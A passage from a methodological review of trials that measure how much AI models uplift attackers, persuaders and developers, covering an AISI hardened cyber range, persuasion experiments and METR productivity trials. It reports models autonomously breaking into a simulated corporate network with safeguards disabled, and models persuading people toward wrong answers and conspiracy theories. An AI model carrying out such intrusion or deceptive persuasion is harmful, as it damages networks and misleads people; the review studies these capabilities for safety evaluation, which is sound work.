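How much a model update biases the results depends on which participants used which version. As in Active Site's trial, an update does not bias a comparison between arms that work over the same weeks, but it can bias comparisons within the AI arm. If most novices took part before an update that increased refusals, and most technical people after it, the novices would appear to benefit more even if skill made no difference. The RAND trial lasted as long as five months, so it matters when each group took part.

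Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers a fixed version of the model for the whole study. If that is impossible, researchers can record which version each person used and spread the skill groups evenly across the study period. A fixed version makes it clearer which effect the trial is estimating, but the model will be older by the time the results appear.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

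By December 2026, agents could complete much harder hacking tasks than those in the RAND trial. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of their target without human help in every completed run. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a much easier test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

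GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. The five-hour run in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, was much shorter than was typical for GPT-6.2 Astra.

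Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A configuration error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended.

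The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, and the models had one narrow goal. Zorz notes that most organisations' networks look very different.

Twelve successes out of twelve give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the success rate. That interval applies only to repeated attacks on this one network, and more runs would not correct for the configuration error, which was present every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the test was not trivially easy and that the newer models were better at it.

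AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the result is not an estimate of uplift. The missing control arm hardly matters for novices, because almost none of them could break into a network like this alone. If they could get the same agent running without its safeguards, their uplift would be close to the agent's own success rate. For experienced hackers, the uplift could be anything from slight to very large, because nobody has published how often they would succeed on this network without AI. AISI also thought a person steering the agent might get better results than the agent did alone.

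## Persuasion experiments: selected believers, bounded attitude scales and fading novelty

In most persuasion experiments, participants stand in for the targets, not for the attackers as in the biology and hacking trials. An AI model argues with them, and researchers measure how far their opinions move. The result is the model's effect on an audience, which differs from a propagandist's uplift, the number of extra people a campaign wins over because it has the model.

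Few experiments measure a propagandist's uplift. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India that tested the model only as the manipulator, not as a tool for human campaigners. This leaves out a large potential source of uplift, which is the number of conversations a campaign can afford. If a chatbot is exactly as persuasive as a paid canvasser, a trial that compares the two will find no uplift, but a campaign that could pay for 1,000 conversations with canvassers might afford a million with the chatbot.

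### Silence, a leaflet or a person

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The model argued for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and some others read a 200-word persuasive message written by AI.

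The table gives the shift in points. The figures marked "about" follow from the published differences and percentages.

| Model | Conversation compared with no persuasion | Message compared with no persuasion | Conversation compared with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 10.1 | About 7.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | About 6.9 | 3.6 |

So the same GPT-4.5 conversation adds 10.5 points for a campaign that would otherwise send nothing, but only 3.6 for one that already sends AI-written leaflets.

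The result also depends on how hard researchers try to make the model persuasive. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt averaged 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Picking the best combinations after seeing the results usually exaggerates their effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues picked them using predictions fitted to other participants' data, which guards against this. Someone planning a campaign would choose the best combination, so 15.9 is the more relevant figure for a risk assessment.

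Akbulut and colleagues had their control group turn over cards that argued for the same side as the model, Gemini 3 Pro, which is a tougher comparison than no persuasion at all. The model beat the cards clearly on investment choices and less clearly on public policy. It did worst on health supplements, where one version strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. But the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the weak result may reflect a strong comparison rather than a harmless model.

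### Which human?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in short online debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received personal details about the participant they were debating, such as age, education and politics. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81% compared with a human who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without them, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% (−16% to 77%).

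This result is better known as the finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is the odds of 1.81 to 1 written as a percentage (1.81/2.81). The percentage excludes ties, but *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* repeats it without mentioning this. Ties are probably common on the five-point scale that Salvi and colleagues used. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 39% of all comparisons and less persuasive in 21%.

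The original paper also concluded that personal details made GPT-4 itself more persuasive (p = 0.04), but that p-value was a calculation error. The corrected p-value in Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) is 0.07, with an interval from −3% to +128%. Only one of the two versions of GPT-4 beat humans significantly, but this does not show that the versions differ from each other, as with skill groups in a biology trial. In the much larger UK experiments, personalisation added only about 0.4 points.

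Salvi and colleagues assigned each participant a side to argue, which further complicates the result. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards their assigned side, perhaps because arguing for a position helped to convince them of it. Part of GPT-4's advantage could therefore be that it countered this drift better than human opponents did.

The human opponents in these debates had no particular reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, some talked to a paid human persuader and some to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, persuaders argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and for the wrong answer on the rest.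 Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6).

These humans had an incentive, but they were online survey panelists, not professional campaigners. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the results of comparing AI with human persuaders vary widely, largely because of context. Saying that a model is "more persuasive than humans" therefore means little without specifying which humans and what setting.

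### Recruiting people because they believe

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They excluded people who rated their belief below the midpoint, then randomly assigned the rest to a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo either argued against the theory or discussed a neutral topic.

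Everyone who qualified had given a high rating, so regression to the mean predicts that their average belief will fall even if nobody argues with them. The neutral conversations show how much it fell.

| Experiment | Fall after debunking | Fall after neutral conversation | Difference between arms in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21.43% | 1.04% | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) |
| Second | 19.41% | 2.94% | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |

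Without a control group, the percentage fall would have overstated the effect by about 5% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Comparing the arms removes this error, along with the effects of answering the question twice and of chatting with an AI on any topic.

The controls probably changed so little because they gave their two ratings only minutes apart. If the average belief is 40 among everyone and 80 among the people selected, a correlation of 0.95 between the two ratings would lower the selected group's average by 2 points without any treatment. If the correlation dropped to 0.6 over a longer gap, the average would fall by 16 points, about as much as the debunking conversation achieved in the first experiment. A control group is therefore even more important for a follow-up weeks later than for the first measurement.

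The figures above come from the original paper, before its data were corrected. In 2026 *Science* published a notice that the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the analysis code and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, as Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

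Regression to the mean can also distort comparisons within a selected sample. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, and the strongest deniers lost the most certainty. Regression alone would produce this pattern, and the strongest deniers also had the most room to fall, so the result does not by itself show that AI works best on the people who seem hardest to reach. The relevant comparison is with people in the control group who began equally certain.

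### Running out of scale

Someone who rates their agreement at 95 out of 100 can move up by only 5 points, however good the argument. For one of their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support, partly to avoid this limit.

The room left on the scale affects who appears easiest to persuade. In the UK experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. They may be more open to argument, but they also had more room to move. If a model closed 15% of the remaining distance to 100 for everyone, a person at 20 would gain 12 points and a person at 80 would gain 3. The first person would appear four times as persuadable, despite the same proportional effect.

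The quiz experiment has a similar problem. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a truthful persuader could raise accuracy by at most about 30 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to about 70.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for right answers | Accuracy when arguing for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2 points) | 55.1% (−15.1 points) |
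| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8 points) | 62.4% (−7.8 points) |

Claude seems better at misleading people than at informing them when the effects are measured in percentage points, but the difference almost disappears when they are measured in odds. Claude multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.0 when truthful and divided them by about 1.9 when deceptive. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the high starting accuracy could have hidden some of the benefit of truthful persuasion, and suggested using questions that people get right about half the time.

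Recruiting people in the middle of the scale also lets an experiment detect shifts in either direction. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models substantially raised belief when arguing for the theory and substantially lowered it when arguing against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. An experiment that recruits only firm believers can't detect increases in belief well, because believers have little room to become more convinced.

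Some researchers count the people who cross a threshold instead of averaging changes in attitude. Akbulut and colleagues recorded a "flip" when someone moved from the opposite side of the midpoint to the model's side. A person who moves from 45 to 55 has flipped, but one who moves from 5 to 45 has not, so the count depends heavily on how many people start near 50. The measure is sensible if crossing the midpoint changes what people do, but opinions can shift a lot without producing many flips.

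### Guessing what the researchers want

People who rate an opinion, hear an argument for it and then rate it again can easily guess what the study is about. Some will change their answer to please the researchers, which is called a demand effect and inflates the apparent persuasion. Others will repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which shrinks it. A control group that answers twice does not fully solve the problem, because only the treated group hears an argument that reveals the study's purpose.

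One remedy is a control group that learns what the researchers think but hears no argument. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 people who endorsed such a theory. According to ADL, the anti-hate organisation that published the study, one control group had the usual neutral conversation and another was told only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy. Belief fell further after a debunking conversation than in either control group, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

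*Just the facts* took a more direct approach, testing eight versions of a debunking conversation on 1,297 people. The effect held whether or not participants were explicitly aware that the AI aimed to change their minds. This is reassuring, but less so if most of the others had guessed the AI's aim.

Financial stakes discourage people from agreeing just to be polite. Quiz takers, for example, earned less if they went along with a wrong answer. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to sign a petition and to donate part of a bonus payment. On public policy, the model significantly increased petition signing compared with the cards, but not donations. The model may have mostly changed what people were willing to say, or few people may donate under any conditions, which would make the effect too small to detect.

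In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, effects on belief also differed from effects on action. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts. Conversations promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief but barely changed the posts, while debunking conversations improved the posts considerably. A study that measured only belief would have missed this difference.

Researchers can also skip the first question for a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether the effect changes. This makes the estimate less precise, since those people have no baseline score.

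### When the advantage fades

Claude's lead over paid human persuaders in the quiz shrank as participants answered more questions. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about 1 point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders did no worse at the end than at the start. A one-question experiment would have shown a lead nearly twice the ten-question average of 7.6 points, and a 30-question experiment might have shown a much smaller one.

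Distrust is a better explanation for this than fading novelty. Liu and colleagues had told quiz takers that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the partner's input might or might not be helpful. Claude's persuasiveness fell by about 1.6 points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but showed no significant decline when it argued for right ones. After quiz takers had once stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of their answers that followed Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Sceptical people would be more likely to have had that experience, which could explain some of the drop, but there was no similar drop with human persuaders.

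If people were learning that Claude was unreliable, the design probably made them learn it faster, because Claude argued for a wrong answer half the time. A propagandist could keep people's trust for longer by mixing a few false claims with many true ones. Ten questions in one sitting are also a poor guide to months of talking to the same assistant, when trust could grow or fade.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to do little to protect them from persuasion. In the debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving further towards its side. This is only a correlation, and they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether participants believed the source was a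 human or an AI. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* attributes the effect to the chatbots' arguments "despite" their being perceived as AI, which would mean that the label slightly reduces persuasion. But with 182 people in its human-label group and 185 in its AI-label group, that experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations or more between labels.

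Evidence is mixed on how long attitude changes last. A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the UK experiments retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In the 2024 conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues found no detectable fading after two months. The estimated change since the conversation was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

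The topics may explain the difference. Someone who learns that a key piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may never hear a reply, whereas people hear new arguments about taxes and immigration every week. But the studies also used different people, models and conversations, so this is only a guess. A single follow-up also can't show whether a shift keeps shrinking or levels off. If 40% of it survives each month, only 16% is left after two months. If it falls to 40% and then levels off, a campaign could start much earlier without losing more of it.

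### A small shift across millions

A shift in opinion too small to notice in one person can matter across a population, but a modest trial won't detect it. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and adjusting for a baseline rating that has a correlation of 0.8 with the final rating reduces the residual standard deviation to 15. With 500 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.9 points either side of the estimate. Detecting a shift of half a point with 80% power takes about 14,000 people per arm. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that an online experiment can recruit that many people, though a laboratory trial can't.

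An average shift doesn't translate directly into votes or actions. An average of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, which might change nobody's behaviour, or that one person in 40 moved by 40 points. Reporting how many people crossed a meaningful line also helps. In the first 2024 conspiracy experiment, 27.4% of people ended below the midpoint after the debunking conversation, compared with 2.4% after the neutral one, so the debunking led about 25 in every 100 people to stop believing on balance.

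Experiments also pay people to take part, whereas a campaign has to attract them. Suppose a campaign sends a chatbot link to 10 million voters and 2% have a proper conversation. If 5% of those change their vote and 40% of the changes last until election day, the campaign gains 4,000 votes. At the same rates, it would gain 200,000 if everyone had the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this the most important practical limit on their results, because it is unclear how many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion outside a survey.

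The campaign's uplift is smaller still, because it could have spent the money on something else. According to *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, election experiments have found that a conversation with an AI advocate shifts candidate preference more than a typical video advertisement. But an advertisement reaches people who would never start the conversation. Opponents can also respond. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, at least among people who received them.

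What a null result rules out depends on how many people a campaign might reach. If 10 million people talk to a chatbot, a change of 0.1 percentage points in how they vote amounts to 10,000 votes. Detecting that change with 80% power, in an electorate split roughly in half, would take nearly 4 million people per arm. Adjusting for how each person had planned to vote would reduce that number, but probably only to hundreds of thousands. An ordinary persuasion experiment that finds no effect can therefore rule out a large shift in public opinion, but not a small one that could still decide a close election.

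## METR's developer trials: learning to use AI and control groups that already have it

METR studies software developers because AI that speeds up programming could also speed up AI research. Its trials document two problems that also affect trials of dangerous capabilities. People in the AI arm may still be learning to use the tools, so the trial measures what beginners can do with them. People may also be so used to AI that they refuse to take part or, if assigned to the control arm, work badly without it or use it anyway.

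### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

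Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. METR (2025) later wrote that people's poor estimates of their own speed-up were a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

Randomising tasks instead of people meant that every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill mattered less. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and they took 34% longer on average. Before the coin flip, the developers had forecast how long each task would take without AI, and Becker and colleagues adjusted for these forecasts to get the 19% figure.

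The result still rests on 16 people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The estimates range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows developers down on average. This range is only a rough guide because its width comes partly from trials on other subjects.

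### Would more practice have helped?

The developers may have been slow because they had not learned to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic live training in Cursor and checked that they could prompt it, accept its changes and undo them.

Becker and colleagues looked for a learning effect in three ways. Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts. Leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks made little difference. The slowdown also showed no clear trend over the first 50 hours of using Cursor, but the one developer with more than 50 hours worked about 25% faster with AI.

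After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including them changes the estimate for the most experienced group from about 25% faster to roughly no change.

Neither version shows much about learning, because with only one or two people in a group, the effect of practice can't be separated from other differences between developers. Leaving out early tasks is a better test in principle, since it follows the same developers over time. But the developers completed an average of only 8.5 AI tasks each, so leaving out the first eight keeps mainly the later work of those who did the most. The trial therefore gives some evidence against a quick gain from basic practice and almost none about the effect of hundreds of hours.

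Becker and colleagues also pointed out that heavy users may lose some of their ability to work without AI. These users' measured uplift would then grow even if they got no better at using AI.

### Learning the AI and learning the task

METR's developers already knew their own code, so anything they learned during the trial was probably about the AI. Novices in a laboratory or a hacking exercise also have to learn the task. Analysing a trial by period can separate the two kinds of learning, as in this invented example of success rates on tasks of equal difficulty.

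| | First month | Second month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| With AI | 25% | 50% | +25 points |
| Uplift | 5 points | 15 points | +10 points |

If practice at the task helps both arms equally, it accounts for 15 points of the AI arm's improvement, and the learning effect accounts for the other 10. A trial that reported only the average uplift of 10 points would overstate the uplift for beginners and understate it for practised users.

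Because the same people work in both months, this analysis can require fewer people than comparing uplift between novices and experts. With a correlation of 0.6 between a person's two results, detecting a change in uplift takes about as many people as detecting an average uplift of the same size. The tasks must be equally hard in both months, or researchers must give them to people in random order.

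The AI arm's extra 10 points could also mean that the AI taught people the task. A final test without AI for either arm would help to check this. If people from the AI arm then beat the controls, they learned something they can use without the model. If they do worse, they may have let the model do work that the controls learned from doing.

Training participants before assignment lets them do some of the learning before the trial's tasks begin. Active Site's laboratory trial did this with a four-hour course for everyone. If researchers train only the AI arm, the measured uplift includes any general benefit of the course, such as better research habits. Training both arms prevents this, but it also makes the controls better at using the tools they are supposed to avoid.

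Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested other approaches, including recruiting people with a certain level of AI skill, stratifying by past AI use and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Active Site checked whether past experience with AI models changed the uplift in cell culture and found no significant difference (p = 0.12), but a trial of that size has little power to detect one.

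Longer trials give participants more practice with AI, but they also give the control group more chances to use it or pick up ideas from people who have it. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realistic use and a clean comparison.

### When developers would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called the results an unreliable signal of AI's effect on developers' productivity at the time.

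| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is statistically significant. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, with a p-value of about 0.02 if the two estimates are independent. But the returning developers had newer tools and more practice, and they were the ones willing to work without AI again. The trial cannot show how much each factor contributed.

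Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. METR (2026) also found that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were not submitting some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR concluded that it was missing the developers and tasks that AI would help most, so its estimates were probably too low.

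That explanation is plausible, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which must have put off some developers whatever they thought of AI. METR acknowledged this but, based on interviews and surveys, considered rising expectations of AI the main cause. Offering randomly chosen developers different rates would have helped to separate the two causes.

The survey figure is also a share of developers, not of tasks, and METR thought that only a minority of tasks were missing. Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, but METR's first trial had shown that such expectations can be very wrong. The missing tasks bias the estimate only if developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up more than others. They probably can when they expect a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without it, even if they misjudge the average speedup.

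### How selection changes the estimate

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40.

| High-gain tasks withheld | Tasks in the trial | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 26% |
| Half | 80 | 20% |
| All | 60 | 10% |

The coin flip works properly in every row, and each estimate is correct for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's whole workload. The same arithmetic applies when the developers who gain most from AI do not take part.

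Abandoning tasks after the coin flip distorts the result more, because it makes the two sets of tasks different. Some developers in METR's second trial were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take two hours without AI and half take six, and AI saves 20% on both. The averages are 3.2 hours with AI and 4 without. If developers abandon half of the long tasks that they have to do without AI, the average without AI falls to 3.3 hours and the apparent saving shrinks to 4%.

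This had not been a serious problem in the first trial. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, for reasons that METR judged unrelated to AI. Developers who finished every task they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI.

Trials of dangerous capabilities can also lose people who don't want to work without AI. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so keen AI users who would not spend eight weeks in the laboratory without it could not take part. If these people gain the most from AI, the trial understates what an attacker experienced with AI could do. A trial could also overstate the benefit of AI if it attracts people who want free access to the best models and are unusually good at using them. Researchers can get some idea of the direction of the bias by recording why people decline and asking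 about their past AI use.

### METR's alternatives

METR proposed several ways round the problem, each with its own cost.

| Alternative | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or break the rules | Less time to learn the tools |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold tasks | The task may not resemble people's own work |
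| AI on all of a person's tasks or on none | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More refusals and less statistical power |
| Surveys and records of AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | No randomly assigned comparison |

METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt a gain that large, and its first trial would suggest the same.

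Measuring uplift on a fixed task also misses how AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. AI halves the time each change takes but doesn't speed up the documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. If the engineer still divides the day equally, they produce four documents and eight changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. Under METR's assumptions, the true gain in value is between 33% and 50%.

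Like the first calculation, a trial that fixes the steps of an attack in advance measures how much AI helps with the route people would take without it. It misses the benefit of switching to a route that AI makes easier.

### How contamination dilutes uplift

Controls may use AI themselves, or they may benefit from someone else's access, for example when a person in the AI arm passes on a tip, which researchers call a spillover. Paskov and colleagues consider the usual precautions against both problems inadequate for trials of AI models, because AI tools are now part of everyday work.

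The uplift lost to contamination is easy to calculate. Let *p*₀ be the success rate without AI and *p*₁ the rate with it, so that the true uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. If a share *c* of the controls use AI as effectively as the AI arm, the controls' success rate becomes (1 − *c*)*p*₀ + *cp*₁. Subtracting that from *p*₁ gives:

measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

The sample size a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so keeping the same power takes about 1/(1 − *c*)² times as many people.

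| Share of controls using AI fully | Uplift lost | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.11 times |
| 10% | 10% | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 20% | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 50% | 4 times |
| 80% | 80% | 25 times |

The risk ratio shrinks too, but not by the same proportion. If AI raises success from 10% to 30% and a fifth of controls use it, the control group's overall success rate rises to 14%. The difference between groups falls from 20 points to 16, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1.

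Dilution moves a result towards zero but does not reverse it, so it cannot explain why METR's developers were slower with AI. Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings of tasks on which they had forbidden AI and found that developers had used it in three, or about 6%. Correcting for that would raise the slowdown only from 19% to about 20%.

In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 controls admitted using AI, and they did so in at most a quarter of sessions, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. If the benefit is proportional to the number of sessions, *c* is at most 4/76 × 0.25, or about 1%. Correcting for this would raise the observed 13.6-point lead in cell culture to about 13.8 points.

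One good AI answer can help a participant more than the share of sessions with AI use would suggest. If the four controls who admitted using AI got its full benefit, the corrected lead would be 14.4 points. If the seven controls who did not answer the question also used it fully, the lead would be 15.9 points. Even that would not change the general picture, and Active Site reached the same conclusions when it excluded the four who admitted using AI. These figures assume that the people who denied using AI told the truth.

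### Search engines, blocking and amnesties

A control group can also get AI help without seeking it, because search engines now include AI summaries. METR's first trial banned AI autocomplete on tasks where AI was not allowed, but it permitted ordinary search engines, some of which use AI. If the summaries gave every control a fifth of the benefit of a full model, the measured uplift would shrink by 20%, the same as if a fifth of the controls had used the model fully.

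Whether that is contamination depends on the estimand. If researchers want to measure what a chatbot adds to today's web search, they should leave the summaries on, because an attacker would see them too. They need to block the summaries only if they want a comparison with no AI at all.

Active Site blocked AI tools and used software to record what people did on its laptops. It could not block AI tools on participants' own devices at home, so it relied on a rule against studying between sessions. Other suggestions from the interviews include recruiting people who do not know one another and scheduling the arms at different times, which limits spillovers.

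Monitoring catches some rule-breakers, and an amnesty after the trial can reveal others by letting participants admit to using AI without losing pay or facing any other penalty. An amnesty probably works best as a surprise, since participants who expect one have less reason to obey the rules.

Some interviewees suggested removing participants who break the rules or excluding their data, but the control participants who turn to a chatbot may be the ones who are stuck. In that case, excluding them makes the uplift look smaller, as happens when the weakest control participants drop out.

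It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the amnesty to estimate *c*. If the measured uplift is 8 points and a fifth of controls admit to using AI fully, the corrected estimate is 8/0.8, or 10 points. This assumes that the rule-breakers gained as much from AI as other people would have. The confidence interval must also be divided by 0.8, so the correction removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision.

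### Comparing a new model with an old one

Another way to handle participants who won't give up AI is to give it to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

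This pilot had one task, and the result depends on how progress slows over time. If the Opus 4.6 users improved little in their last few hours, a small advantage for Fable 5 could look like a large time saving.

The design gives participants much less reason to refuse to take part, withhold tasks or break the rules, although people with the older model may still be tempted to use the newer one. Researchers may also be able to hide which model each person has, so that expectations affect both arms more equally.

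However, the comparison measures a different effect. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 25% with an older model and 30% with a new one.

| Comparison | Uplift | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Older model against no AI | 15 points | About 100 |
| New model against no AI | 20 points | About 60 |
| New model against older model | 5 points | About 1,250 |

The 20 points measure the total effect of AI, while the 5 points are what the new release adds for someone who already has the older model. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the 5-point figure if attackers can already get the older one. But a new model that adds little may still be dangerous, because the older one may already be dangerous.

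Trials that compare each new model with its predecessor can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If six successive releases each add 5 points, the total is 30, but each trial would measure only 5. One practitioner described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by comparing every release with the same old model, if they can still access that model.

The performance of a no-AI arm can also change over time. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers used to AI now work more slowly without it than engineers did before they had it. In its illustration, a task that took eight hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI. If the task takes five hours with AI, the speed-up is 4x relative to today's unaided engineers but only 1.6x relative to those of 2024.

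Both figures are correct, but the larger one measures the effect of losing AI today, and the smaller one measures what AI has added since 2024. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, quotes a definition that measures uplift against "status quo tools", such as internet search. For many people those tools now include an AI model, so readers can interpret a result only if the trial reports its date and the tools its control arm had.

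Companies could make models easier to compare by releasing a new model to randomly chosen users first. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that this would take little extra work, because companies often release products in stages anyway.

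## Designs that can support a claim of no meaningful uplift

Nearly all the trials described so far were designed to detect uplift. When they found no statistically significant uplift, developers and commentators often wrongly took the result as reassurance. Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades, because they sometimes need to show that one treatment is about as good as another, and they have developed trial designs for that purpose.

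### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary trial, called a superiority trial, starts from the assumption that the AI makes no difference and tests whether the data are strong enough to reject it. An equivalence trial starts from the assumption that the uplift is at least as large as the equivalence margin. If the trial is too small to reject that assumption, the assumption stands, so running a tiny trial is no longer an easy way to get a reassuring result.

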